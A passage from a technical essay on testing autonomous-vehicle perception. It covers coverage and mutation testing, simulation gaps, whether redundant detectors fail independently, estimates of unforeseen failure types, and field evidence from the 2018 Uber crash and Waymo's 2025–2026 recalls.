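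In the toy network, an engineer can make a mutant by removing h₃ from the score. Both passing tests still give "pedestrian", so the mutant survives even though neuron coverage is 100%. The bright scene (1.0, 0.7) kills it, because the original network's score is −0.4 and the mutant's is 0.3. Unlike neuron coverage, mutation testing shows here that the two tests never checked the effect of h₃.

But the mutant is right about the bright scene and the original network is wrong. Killing a mutant shows only that the tests can detect a change, and engineers still need labels to tell which version is correct. Retraining a network on the same data from different random starting weights also changes its output on some images, so almost any large test set would "kill" an undamaged copy. Engineers therefore have to train several copies of the original and of each mutant and check whether the two groups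 differ by more than chance would explain.

### Coverage of conditions and the RISC result

Coverage of conditions such as rain or darkness is more directly connected to failures than coverage of neurons. For example, a test set without fog would have hidden the weakness that Herd and colleagues found in their detector. But it is difficult to show that a particular way of choosing conditions finds more failures than a simpler one.

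*RISC* (2026), a method for choosing road images that represent risky conditions, illustrates this. On 1,000 road frames, a measure called "critical failure discovery" rose from 34.0% to 98.5%. This could be taken to mean that the method finds almost three times as many failures.

The measure counts only frames in a risk slice, a subset that the researchers had marked as risky. Of the 1,000 frames, 366 are in a risk slice. A random sample would therefore score at most about 37% on average, even if the detector failed on every frame in the sample. Selecting frames only from the risk slices raises that maximum to 100% and doesn't require running the detector.

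The baseline of 34.0% was already 93% of the random sample's ceiling. Engineers picking frames at random from within the risk slices could also have expected to score about 93%. Any further skill in selecting frames could therefore add at most about six percentage points. A fairer test would compare the method with random selection inside the same slices and count the pedestrians the detector missed.

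Night and glare were too rare among the 1,000 frames for the method to increase their share. Any method that selects from existing recordings has this limit. Engineers can record more frames at night, or simulate them if results on simulated frames predict results on real ones well enough.

### The same detector on real and simulated scenes

The simulation gap is the difference between a component's behaviour on simulated and on real data. The most direct way to measure it is to make a simulated copy of each real scene and run the same detector on both. Suppose an engineer does this for 1,000 pedestrians:

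| | Missed in the copy | Found in the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Missed in the real image | 30 | 50 |
| Found in the real image | 50 | 870 |

The miss rate is 8% on both real and simulated images, so the averages show no gap. Yet only 30 of the 80 real misses also occurred in simulation, and the other 50 simulated misses did not occur on real images. The simulator is still somewhat informative, because only about six pedestrians would be missed in both settings if the misses were unrelated. In this case, it would estimate the overall miss rate well but would not reliably identify which failures to repair.

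Gaidon, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Virtual Worlds as Proxy for Multi-Object Tracking Analysis*, made simulated copies of five real driving videos from KITTI, a public data set. Car-tracking software built on networks trained with real images behaved similarly on the originals and the copies. The researchers then changed the weather in the copies to fog and rain, but they had no matching real videos, so the comparison supports the simulator only in the fair weather of the original recordings. The same problem affects every matched comparison of rare scenes, such as fog at night, because engineers with enough real recordings of those scenes would have less need to simulate them.

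Fahmy and colleagues started from real failures instead, and reproduced most of the groups of failures in simulation. But their scenes were of a driver's head and face, which are much simpler than a street, and the result doesn't show what share of the failures found only in simulation would also occur in reality.

Training on X-Plane images alone worked almost as well as training on real ones for Chigot and colleagues' daytime runway detector, but not for the *LARD 2.0* detector when it had to handle images from other sources. A small gap between simulated and real images on one task and dataset therefore doesn't guarantee a small gap on another.

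### The same tests in two simulators

When real recordings are missing, engineers can at least compare simulators with each other. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* tested a pedestrian detection system in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. The search for dangerous scenarios worked in both, but identical scenarios produced notably different results, both in which tests violated the safety requirements and in how the cars and pedestrians moved. The researchers recommend using more than one simulator.

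The disagreements between two simulators set a minimum for their combined errors. If they disagree in 40 of 100 scenarios about whether the car hits the pedestrian, exactly one of them is wrong in each of those 40. Together they make at least 40 errors, so at least one simulator is wrong in 20 or more scenarios. Agreement doesn't show that they are right, because both may leave out the same thing, such as dirt on the lens.

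### Image tests and driving tests

Most of the scores in this section come from images tested separately. In a moving car, each output affects what the camera records next, so an engineer also has to ask whether a good score on images means the car will drive safely.

Two steering networks can get the same score on an image test even though only one of them would leave its lane. Suppose both have an average error of one degree. The first errs by a degree to the left and to the right in alternate frames, so its errors nearly cancel, while the second always errs to the left. At 50 km/h, a car heading one degree off course drifts about half a metre sideways in two seconds.

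Haq, Shin and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, tested networks that steer a car both on images and in a simulator. Large errors on images always led to serious safety violations in the simulator, but the simulated drives also revealed many violations that the image tests had missed. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, found that two networks with the same error on images could differ dramatically in how well they drove. Error on images correlated more closely with driving quality when they chose better validation data and a better error measure.

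On this evidence, poor results on images are a good reason to reject a steering network, but good results are only weak support for accepting one. Pedestrian detectors may behave somewhat differently, since missing a pedestrian in a single frame often does no harm. But SMIRK still had two collisions in simulation despite good image results. The driving tests in all these studies took place in simulators, so the simulation gap applies to them too.

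### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would count the real pedestrians a detector misses after engineers have used coverage or simulation results to choose its training data. Researchers could give several groups the same pedestrian detector, a large pool of unlabelled recordings and enough money to label 2,000 images. One group would choose images at random, and three others would choose by k-multisection coverage, by surprise and by listed conditions. A fifth would spend the same money on simulated scenes. Each group would retrain the detector on its images several times, from different random starting weights. The researchers would then test every version on the same new recordings, labelled by people who did not know which group had produced which detector. If the detectors from the coverage groups missed no fewer real pedestrians than those from the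 random group, choosing images by coverage would not have been worth the effort.

Using such scores as evidence for acceptance requires a separate test. Researchers could take 30 different detectors, record each one's simulated miss rate before measuring its real miss rate, and compare the two rankings. With 30 detectors, the correlation between the rankings has to reach about 0.36 to be distinguishable from chance. Researchers should also check whether the simulated miss rate predicts real misses any better than the miss rate on a modest set of ordinary real images does.

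Collecting the real test data would be the main expense. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the miss rate from 2% to 1.5%, researchers need about 10,800 independent pedestrians for each version of the detector. Testing all versions on the same pedestrians usually reduces that number. This is feasible for daytime traffic. But if only one pedestrian in 1,000 appears in night fog, researchers would have to record about 10.8 million pedestrians in ordinary driving to get 10,800 in those conditions, so they would have to send cars out specifically on foggy nights.

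## Do different networks fail independently?

Recording millions of pedestrians to verify one detector is so expensive that some engineers propose using two detectors and braking if either one reports a pedestrian. If each misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian only once in a million encounters:

$$P(\text{both miss})=P(A\text{ misses})\times P(B\text{ misses})=0.001\times 0.001=0.000001$$

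By the 3/n rule, showing directly that two detectors both miss the same pedestrian at most once in a million would take 3 million pedestrians without a joint miss. Showing that each detector misses at most one in 1,000 takes only 3,000 pedestrians without a miss, and multiplying the two rates gives one in a million. But the multiplication is valid only if a miss by one detector makes a miss by the other no more likely.

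### Mobileye's two subsystems

Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance systems, bases its self-driving design on this calculation. The design has two subsystems, one using only cameras and the other only radar and lidar. Each has to build a complete model of the surroundings on its own. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) contrasts this with the usual sensor fusion, which combines all the readings into one model. The company ran two fleets of development cars, one for each subsystem, to check that either subsystem could drive a car alone.

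In its published safety methodology, Mobileye calculates the probability of missing a critical object by multiplying the two subsystems' probabilities of missing it. It counts only perception errors that inevitably lead to a crash, which are much rarer than misses in single images.

In *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles*, Weast (2020), who worked at Intel when it was Mobileye's parent company, assumes that each of two subsystems fails once in 10,000 hours. He multiplies the two probabilities (0.0001 × 0.0001) to get a one in 100 million chance that both fail in the same hour. He calls this 10,000 times safer than a human driver, but it is 2,000 times safer by his own figure for humans of one injury crash in 50,000 hours.

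If the subsystems failed independently, the 3/n rule would require 30,000 failure-free hours of testing for each, instead of 300 million for the whole system. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* makes a similar comparison, between tens of thousands of hours of validation data and hundreds of millions.

Mobileye still uses the argument. In its annual report for 2025, Mobileye claims a "quadratic improvement" because the system fails only if two subsystems fail at the same time. It also says its new imaging radar has "almost fully independent failure modes" from the cameras.

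The current design can also handle disagreements that a simple vote cannot settle, such as where the lane is. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, describe three parts. A primary system estimates the lane's position, a guardian checks the estimate, and a fallback supplies another estimate if the guardian rejects the first. If each part fails with probability ε, the combination can fail in three ways:

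- The primary is wrong and the guardian accepts its estimate.
- The primary is wrong, the guardian rejects its estimate, and the fallback is wrong too.
- The guardian rejects a correct estimate and the fallback is wrong.

If the failures are independent, these probabilities add up to 3ε² − 2ε³, the same as for a majority vote among three sensors. For ε = 0.001, that is about three in a million. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, Mobileye's chief executive and chief technology officer, state that their theorem assumes independence.

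A majority vote or a guardian also helps with false alarms. If a car brakes whenever either of two detectors reports a pedestrian, it will brake for almost every false alarm from either one. Weast considers false alarms mainly a matter of comfort, as long as following drivers keep a safe distance.

### When both detectors find the same encounters hard

Suppose 1% of encounters are hard, perhaps because the pedestrian is half hidden. Each of two detectors misses 10% of the pedestrians in hard encounters and none of the others, so it misses one in 1,000 overall. Suppose also that the detectors' errors are independent within the hard encounters. Both miss the pedestrian in 10% × 10% = 1% of hard encounters, which is one encounter in 10,000. Multiplying the overall rates gives one in 1,000,000, which is a hundred times too low.

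The result depends on how concentrated the misses are. In every row of this table, each detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000:

| Share of encounters that are hard | Misses by each detector in hard encounters | Both detectors miss |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10% | 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.2% | 50% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

Engineers who know only each detector's overall miss rate cannot tell which row applies. In the last row, the second detector is useless.

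Eckhardt and Lee published a general version of this argument in 1985, for programs that separate teams write to the same specification. They define θ(x) as the probability that a program from such a team fails on input x, which measures how difficult x is. Averaged over all inputs as they occur in use, the probability that two such programs both fail is

$$E[\theta^2]=(E[\theta])^2+\mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

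The first term is the estimate that assumes independence. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, and otherwise it raises the joint failure rate. In the example with 1% hard encounters, the first term is 0.000001 and the variance is 0.000099, so the joint failure rate is one in 10,000.

Mobileye's best reply is that cameras and lidar do not find the same encounters difficult. Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to programs developed by different methods, with difficulties θ_A and θ_B:

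$$P(\text{both fail})=E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B]+\mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

The covariance can be negative. If darkness is hard only for the cameras and heavy spray only for radar and lidar, joint failures could be rarer than the independent estimate. But even a small overlap can make them much more common. Suppose 1% of encounters are hard for each subsystem, each misses 10% of pedestrians in its hard encounters, and a tenth of those encounters are hard for both. Both subsystems then miss one pedestrian in 100,000, ten times the independent estimate.

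### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the independence assumption on conventional software. They had 27 versions of a program written separately to the same specification, then ran each on a million inputs. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) reports that the average failure rate was 0.0007 per input and that Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

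Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs. If the 27 programs had failed independently, with an average failure rate of 0.0007, we would expect joint failures on at most about 170 inputs (351 pairs × 0.0007² × 1,000,000). The actual number was at least seven times as high. The programmers had worked separately, but some of them still made mistakes that affected the same inputs.

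Redundancy can still improve reliability. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, point out that voting among three of these programs was, on average, considerably more reliable than using one. They also cite aircraft controls and railway signalling as areas where diverse systems have worked very reliably. But they object to claiming a failure probability of one in a million because two versions each fail once in 1,000.

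### Why tests cannot establish independence at very low rates

Butler and Finelli show that even a long test can fail to reveal dependence between failures. Suppose each version of a program fails with probability 10⁻⁵ per hour. If the versions failed independently, two would fail together about once in 10¹⁰ hours. Suppose they instead fail together once in 10⁷ hours, a thousand times as often. In a test lasting 100 years, or about 876,000 hours, the expected number of joint failures is 0.09. The engineers would probably see none and might conclude that the versions were independent.

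Measuring the dependence between the subsystems does not help either. If the camera subsystem fails once per 10,000 hours, Weast's joint rate of one failure in 100 million hours requires that the other subsystem fail in at most one of every 10,000 camera failures. To show this with 95% confidence, engineers would need to observe 30,000 camera failures with no shared failure. That would take 300 million hours, as long as testing the complete system. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can disprove independence but cannot confirm it for extremely reliable systems. The saving that Mobileye claims therefore comes from assuming independence, which the shorter tests cannot check.

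Operating robotaxis will eventually provide some direct evidence of how often networks fail together. According to CNA's *Self-driving tech supplier Mobileye plans US robotaxi service next year* (2026), Mobileye plans to deploy about 100 robotaxis in an American city from 2027 and roughly 17,000 within five years. If each car drove ten hours a day, 100 cars would cover 365,000 hours in a year. A year without a joint failure would put an upper bound on the joint failure rate of about one in 120,000 hours. Even 17,000 cars would need almost five years to reach 300 million hours, and a software update could weaken the evidence.

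*The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) requires a self-driving system both to fail no more often than human drivers and to avoid unreasonable risks.

### Overlap between vision networks

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared which images different networks and people misclassified. Convolutional networks made very similar errors whatever their architecture, but their errors overlapped with human errors only slightly more than expected by chance.

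*No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) compared networks that differed in their training settings, architecture, training objective or data. Networks whose training differed more made less correlated errors. Changing the data or the objective had a larger effect than changing the architecture. Two networks that each classified about 76.5% of the photographs in ImageNet correctly reached 83.4% when combined.

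An architecture search can therefore produce many different networks with little independence between their failures, especially if they all learn from the same images. Engineers who want two camera detectors with different errors should probably start by collecting separate training data for each. But both studies concern classifiers with error rates far above one in 1,000, so their results may not apply to the rare misses that cause crashes.

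Using a different sensor should further reduce the overlap in failures, because lidar and radar emit their own signals and still work in the dark. Some overlap remains, since a parked van can hide a child from both a camera and a lidar, and thick fog weakens both. Radar is less affected by fog but receives only a weak reflection from a person.

Shared training can also undo some of the benefit of separate sensors. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz describe saving a lot of human labelling by labelling data automatically with the help of a powerful lidar, and by training smaller networks to imitate a large "teacher" network. But if both subsystems learned from the same automatic labels, and those labels left out people lying on the road, both might learn to ignore such people.

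Any developer with labelled recordings can measure how much ordinary misses overlap. Suppose the cameras miss 2% of pedestrians and radar-lidar misses 3%. If radar-lidar also misses 30% of the pedestrians that the cameras missed, the joint miss rate is 0.6%, ten times the 0.06% expected if the misses were independent. Such a result would be a strong reason not to multiply the two miss rates. A low overlap would be encouraging, but misses that lead to crashes may overlap more than ordinary ones.

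### Perception and driving policy failing on the same hazard

Mobileye assesses the driving policy, which decides how to steer and brake, separately from perception. The policy follows Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for keeping safe distances, and is meant never to cause a crash. But Weast acknowledges that these rules need accurate positions and speeds for other road users. If the detector reports a pedestrian half a second late at 50 km/h, the car has already travelled seven metres, which leaves less room to brake or steer.

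Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) model the dependence between perception and policy failures in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*. In their model, perception can detect a hazard in time, detect it late or miss it, and the policy can fail more often after a late detection. They used recordings of human driving to estimate how often cars brake, but chose the policy's failure rates themselves.

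In Popov and colleagues' combined study, the policy's failure rate after timely detection determined almost all of the accident risk, largely because of the rates they chose. In one case, perception initially overlooks one hazard in 10,000, and late detection makes the policy 100 times as likely to fail. Late detections then add only about 1% to the policy's average failure rate. If perception overlooked one hazard in 100, late detections would roughly double that rate. Popov and colleagues call a perception failure probability of one in 10,000 very optimistic, so the result is weak evidence that the dependence can be ignored.

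### A channel simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to multiply two probabilities without assuming that two channels fail independently. They pair a complex channel A, which is reliable but will sometimes fail, with a channel B so simple that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail. Burns and Littlewood summarise the result as

$$P(\text{system fails})\le P(A\text{ fails})\times P(B\text{ is imperfect})$$

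The calculation pessimistically assumes that if B has any fault, it fails every time A does. Whether B has a fault depends only on its design, so it does not vary with the inputs that make A fail. If A fails once in 1,000 demands and the probability that B has a fault is also one in 1,000, the probability that the system fails on a given demand is at most one in a million.

An assessor still has to estimate both probabilities, and one mistaken belief could make both estimates too optimistic. Burns and Littlewood argue that when the requirement is to finish calculations on time, engineers can avoid this by testing how long channel A takes and analysing a much simpler channel B mathematically. Both channels would still fail if the engineers had set the wrong deadlines.

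A pedestrian detector cannot serve as channel B, because it is certain to be imperfect and the formula then gives no benefit. A channel with a simpler task, such as checking whether lidar points show a clear path ahead, is more promising. *Certified Control* tries a related design in simulation and on a small racing car. The main controller must supply evidence that its planned action is safe, such as lidar readings of an empty lane, and a small program checks it.

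Engineers might be able to prove that such a program is correct for every set of readings. They could not prove that the lidar registers every object, because a dark coat may reflect too little light. For an obstacle check of this kind, the bound needs a second term:

$$P(\text{both miss})\le P(A\text{ misses})\,P(\text{program } B\text{ is imperfect})+P(A\text{ misses and the lidar registers nothing})$$

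If A misses one person in 1,000 and the program has a one in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, the first term is one in a million. If the lidar also fails to register 1% of the people A misses, the second term is one in 100,000, ten times as large. A perfect program would not reduce the second term, and engineers would have to estimate it from recordings of people both channels missed.

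## What can be concluded about failure modes nobody foresaw?

ISO 21448 requires engineers to evaluate the risk from hazardous scenarios that nobody has foreseen, as well as from known ones such as a lidar failing to register dark coats. Engineers can measure how often a known failure occurs, but they have no way to test individually for unforeseen ones. A log of past failures does give them some information about how many new kinds to expect.

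### The Good-Turing estimate

Suppose engineers log 200 failures of a pedestrian detector and sort them into types, such as "person carrying a surfboard". Forty of the types appear only once. The statistician I. J. Good published a simple estimate for this situation in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. If n₁ is the number of types seen once and N is the number of failures, the probability that the next failure is of a new type is about

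$$P(\text{new type})\approx\frac{n_1}{N}=\frac{40}{200}=0.2$$

The reason is that any failure in the log can be treated as if it came after the other 199. It would then have been new only if its type appears nowhere else in the log, which is true of 40 of the 200 failures. The estimate does not require a list of all possible types, or even a guess at how many there are.

It is only moderately precise. If another 20 types appear exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 0.12 to 0.28. Good and Toulmin later showed how to estimate the number of new types that a second log of the same length would add:

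$$n_1-n_2+n_3-n_4+\dots$$

If a log of 200 failures contains 40 types seen once, 20 seen twice, 10 seen three times and 5 seen four times, the next 200 failures would add about 25 new types. The remaining failures in the log belong to a few very common types, which hardly affect the estimate. Doubling the test is therefore unlikely to complete the list of failure types.

If the 200 failures occurred over a million miles, the estimate also implies that about 40 failures per million miles will be of types not in the log. But it doesn't account for severity, so the next new failure could be a harmless flicker in a bounding box or a failure to detect a child.

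### When the estimate breaks down

The calculation assumes that the next failure comes from the same distribution as the logged ones. When a company moves its cars from Phoenix to a city with snow and trams, the old log contains no failures involving either, and the number of failure types seen once in Phoenix can't be used to estimate how many such failures there will be. New software can also change how often old failures occur and which failures are possible.

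The result also depends on how engineers define a type. If they group a surfboard, a ladder and a mattress as "person carrying a large object", three types seen once each become one type seen three times. The estimate falls from 0.2 to 0.185 although the detector hasn't changed, and it would fall to zero if the types were broad enough.

Repairs can also make the estimate less useful. If engineers successfully repair every failure type as soon as it appears, each type will appear in the log only once and the estimate will be 1. This is correct, since every further failure will be of a new type, but it no longer helps anyone decide whether the system is nearly finished. For that, engineers have to look at how many miles pass between new types.

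### Heavy-tailed surprises

Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University argues in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that repeatedly driving, finding failures and fixing them may never make a car safe enough. He is concerned that surprises on the road may have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a very large number of rare kinds together make up much of the total.

If kind i occurs λᵢ times per mile and engineers repair each kind permanently after its first appearance, the expected rate of surprises after T miles is

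$$R(T)=\sum_i \lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i T}$$

The table applies this to two imaginary cars, each of which starts with one surprise every 10,000 miles.

| | Few common kinds | Many rare kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 10 | 100,000 |
| Frequency of each kind | Once per 100,000 miles | Once per billion miles |
| Kinds found and repaired in a million miles | Almost certainly all 10 | About 100 |
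| Surprises afterwards | One per 220 million miles | One per 10,010 miles |

The team with many rare kinds has made ten times as many repairs but achieved almost nothing. A real car probably has a mixture of common and rare kinds of failure, so repairs would help a lot at first, then less and less. If the frequency of the i-th most common kind is proportional to 1/i², a tenfold reduction in surprises takes 100 times as much driving. If it is proportional to 1/i^1.25, the same reduction takes 100,000 times as much.

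Koopman's argument is compatible with the Good-Turing estimate. Nearly all of the second team's first 100 failures would be of types seen once, so the estimate would be close to 1, and the team could tell from it that the next failure would probably be of a new type. The estimate doesn't give the team a way to shorten the tail. Koopman presents the heavy tail as a possibility and did not measure it, but a company with a large fleet could check its own log for how quickly new types become rarer.

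He concludes that a car must also detect when it is in an unfamiliar situation and stay safe there. That requires a runtime monitor, which can miss inputs that the detector treats as ordinary.

### Subgroups that an average hides

Medical imaging provides good evidence that a dangerous type of failure can go unnoticed in data that experts have already labelled. Yet engineers have so far sorted failures into types as if the types were obvious.

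*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) studied a network that looks for a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. The probability that a random X-ray with the condition got a higher score than a random one without it was 0.87 overall. It was 0.94 for patients with a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, and 0.77 for patients without one.

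Patients with a drain have already been diagnosed, so the network did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis, those without a drain. The original labels recorded only whether the lung had collapsed, so a radiologist had to go back through the images and mark the drains to discover the difference in performance.

A pedestrian detector could have the same weakness if it relied on the stripes of a crossing. It would find most people at crossings but fewer of those who step into the road elsewhere, and its average score would look good if most people in the test images were at crossings.

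### Clustering errors to find unnamed groups

In *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs*, Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2022) assume that engineers cannot guess every cause of failure. Their method, SAFE, takes the images that a network got wrong and groups them without predefined categories. An engineer then looks at a few images from each group and tries to name what they have in common. For a network that estimates where a driver is looking, the images in one group might all show closed eyes.

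SAFE passes each image through VGG-16, a network trained on ordinary photographs, and keeps 512 numbers from its last convolutional stage, because comparing images pixel by pixel would group them by brightness and position. It reduces these numbers to a shorter list and applies density-based clustering, which forms groups of any shape wherever many images lie close together. Unlike SEDE, the method Fahmy and colleagues used on driver-monitoring networks, SAFE needs no access to the inside of the network under test. Carmakers that buy a network from a supplier often lack that access.

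SAFE also helps repair the network. Engineers collect new unlabelled images, and SAFE picks out those that resemble the groups of errors. People label only these, and the network trains on them together with the original data. In tests on six networks, retraining improved accuracy by up to 35%.

Clustering works best on failures that have already happened many times. A density-based algorithm needs several similar images to form a group, so it would treat most of the 40 failure types seen only once as noise. The Good-Turing estimate depends on those types. Clustering also requires that someone has noticed the outputs were wrong, and it can separate two causes only if VGG-16 represents them differently.

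Attaoui and colleagues explain that most projects have no record of the true causes of failures, so researchers have to judge clusters by internal measures, such as how compact they are. Even if a cluster of dark images is compact, the cause of the failures could be the darkness, or it could be that the people in the images are all wearing hoods.

### Whether finding and fixing converges

Software engineers have studied repeated repair since the 1970s with reliability growth models, which extrapolate the failure rate from the bugs found so far. Butler and Finelli worked through an example using data from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. In a program called A1, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.00077 over six stages of repair. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms:

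$$\ln p_i = 0.2358-1.415\,i$$

Here pᵢ is the failure rate at stage i, and each repair divides it by about 4.1. If the probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be at most 10⁻⁹, and the component processes ten inputs per second, then the failure probability per input can be at most 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵. According to the line, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that level.

The final bugs are extremely rare. The 23rd would cause a failure about once in 10¹⁴ inputs. At ten inputs per second, engineers would wait an average of 340,000 years to see it. For the other five programs in the experiment, the wait for the last bug that had to be found ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. For a slow system that receives one input per minute, the wait was still between 19 and 66 years, even with testing at 1,000 times normal speed against a similar requirement.

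Under the same model, a modest target is much easier to reach. To get A1 below one failure per million inputs, engineers would have to remove nine bugs, and the ninth would take about seven hours to appear. Finding and fixing bugs can therefore bring failure rates down to moderate levels quickly. At ten inputs per second, though, one failure per million inputs still means a failure about every 28 hours.

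The fitted line is also optimistic about A1. The failure rate fell by a factor of only about 1.5 with each of the last three recorded repairs. At that pace, the program would need about 65 more repairs instead of fewer than 20. Koopman's argument would predict such a slowdown, although six data points from one program are little evidence for that argument.

Trained networks fit the model even less well. A programmer can often fix one bug without changing the rest of the code, but retraining a detector on images of surfboards can change its response to ladders. A repair might therefore raise the failure rate, and counting bugs would not reveal the increase.

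### The Uber crash of 2018

The first pedestrian death in a crash with an automated test car happened in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. An Uber car hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, published its findings in 2019.

The sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily into the car's path. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians who cross the road away from a crossing.

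The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency manoeuvres to avoid braking for false alarms, so the car began to slow only 0.2 seconds before impact. The safety driver was looking at a phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate management of safety risks as a contributing factor.

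A test that checked only whether the sensors had detected an object would have counted this encounter as a success. It is not unusual for a pedestrian to cross a road away from a crossing, and engineers could easily have foreseen that situation. To foresee the failure, they would also have had to work out how unstable labels would affect the tracking software and what the delay would then cause.

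### Waymo's recalls

Waymo's recalls provide a much longer field record. For a robotaxi fleet, a recall is usually a software update or a restriction on where the cars may drive, and the company reports it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Waymo made five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026.

| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did | Whether the software recognised the hazard |
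|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove past stopped school buses | Yes, the cars stopped or began to stop |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Drove into flood water | Yes, in the recorded incident |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway work zones | Not always |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Not always |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Moved off against an officer's signal | Yes, until other vehicles hid the officer |

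Human drivers are familiar with all of these situations, and any list of test conditions would probably include them. But nobody foresaw how the software would handle them in particular circumstances.

Two features interacted to cause the school-bus fault. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars had long been programmed to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 then changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, some cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they were in its way and drove on while its lights were flashing or its stop arm was out.

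NHTSA notes that Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July 2025, a month before that release. If Waymo is right that the release introduced the fault, even a perfect log of those miles would have contained no example of it. A Good-Turing estimate from the log, even if accurate for the old software, could therefore have been useless for the new version.

Monitoring the fleet did reveal the fault within weeks. Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and the first known case happened on 22 September, after about two million miles of driving at the weekly rate NHTSA cites. Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, when they analysed why its cars were passing stopped school buses more often. The cars received 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November, and Waymo did not finish installing the fix until 17 November.

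### The school-bus incidents after the fix

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's finding that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March 2026.

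Most of the incidents came after the fix, but this is weak evidence that the fix failed to reduce them. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and almost a year passed between the fix and the inquiry. If NHTSA's count covers that whole period, about 85% of the incidents would fall after the fix even if the weekly number stayed the same. To judge whether the fix reduced the problem, investigators need to know how many stopped school buses the cars met in each period. The later incidents do show that the cars still passed stopped school buses after the fix.

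They may have done so for a different reason. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one case in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car stopped for the bus and sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

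In that case, the car's first response was right and a human error undid it. An engineer who logged only "passed a school bus" would group this incident with those of September 2025 and might conclude that the software fix had failed. Logging the cause would identify it as a new type of failure. NHTSA's inquiry is meant to determine what caused the later incidents.

### Freeway work zones and California's ban

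The freeway recall of June 2026 followed 13 entries into work zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one on 11 April and five on 19 April in Phoenix, and seven on 18 May in the San Francisco Bay Area. In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise ramp closure signs. In the Bay Area, they drove between cones because the software did not recognise the work zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

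Twelve of the 13 entries are from two days. Every car in a fleet runs similar software, so a layout that confuses one can confuse the next few that arrive. A Good-Turing estimate should probably count these incidents as two or three independent failures. Otherwise, a type of failure seen at only one place on one night looks common, and the estimate of how much remains undiscovered is too low.

Waymo restricted freeway driving, improved the recognition of work zones and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. All affected cars had the new software by 29 June. According to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese report on the later recall filings, another eight cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo then narrowed the conditions in which its cars could use freeways, but three more entered a coned-off work zone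 on 9 November.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and pointed out that the problem had returned despite corrective actions taken after May. The ban also followed a 6 November incident in which a Waymo car tried to get around police vehicles that were slowing traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Waymo also stopped driverless freeway service in other states.

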